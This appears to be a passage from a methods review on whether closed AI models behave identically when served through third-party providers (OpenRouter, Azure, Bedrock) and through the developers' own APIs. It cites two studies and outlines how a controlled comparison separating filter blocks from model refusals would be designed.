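*AgentProv* (2026) gives the most reassuring result for closed models. It compared which software tools a model chooses for a task, and found no difference between OpenAI's models on OpenRouter and on OpenAI's own service. The test could tell all nine OpenAI models apart, so it wasn't simply too weak to find a difference. But nobody outside OpenRouter can see how it handles a request. OpenRouter may have passed the study's requests straight to OpenAI, in which case the study compared OpenAI's service with itself.

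The only direct comparison with a large cloud is a remark in an appendix to *IRONIC* (2025), which tested whether models could recognise sarcasm in captioned images. The researchers used GPT-4o on Azure, with the filter set to block only content rated high in severity. Even so, the filter blocked or the model refused more than 50 images. OpenAI's own service returned results for the same images. Azure's filter is the most likely explanation, but the researchers didn't separate blocks from refusals, and the model might have answered some of the images on a second attempt anyway.

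A proper study would have to separate these causes. The researchers would need to sample the same version of the model on both services over the same days, with the same settings and no added instructions. They would also need to record blocked requests separately from the model's own refusals. If they had compared Claude on Bedrock with Anthropic's service on 31 August 2025, they would probably have found a difference caused by a fault in Anthropic's copy.
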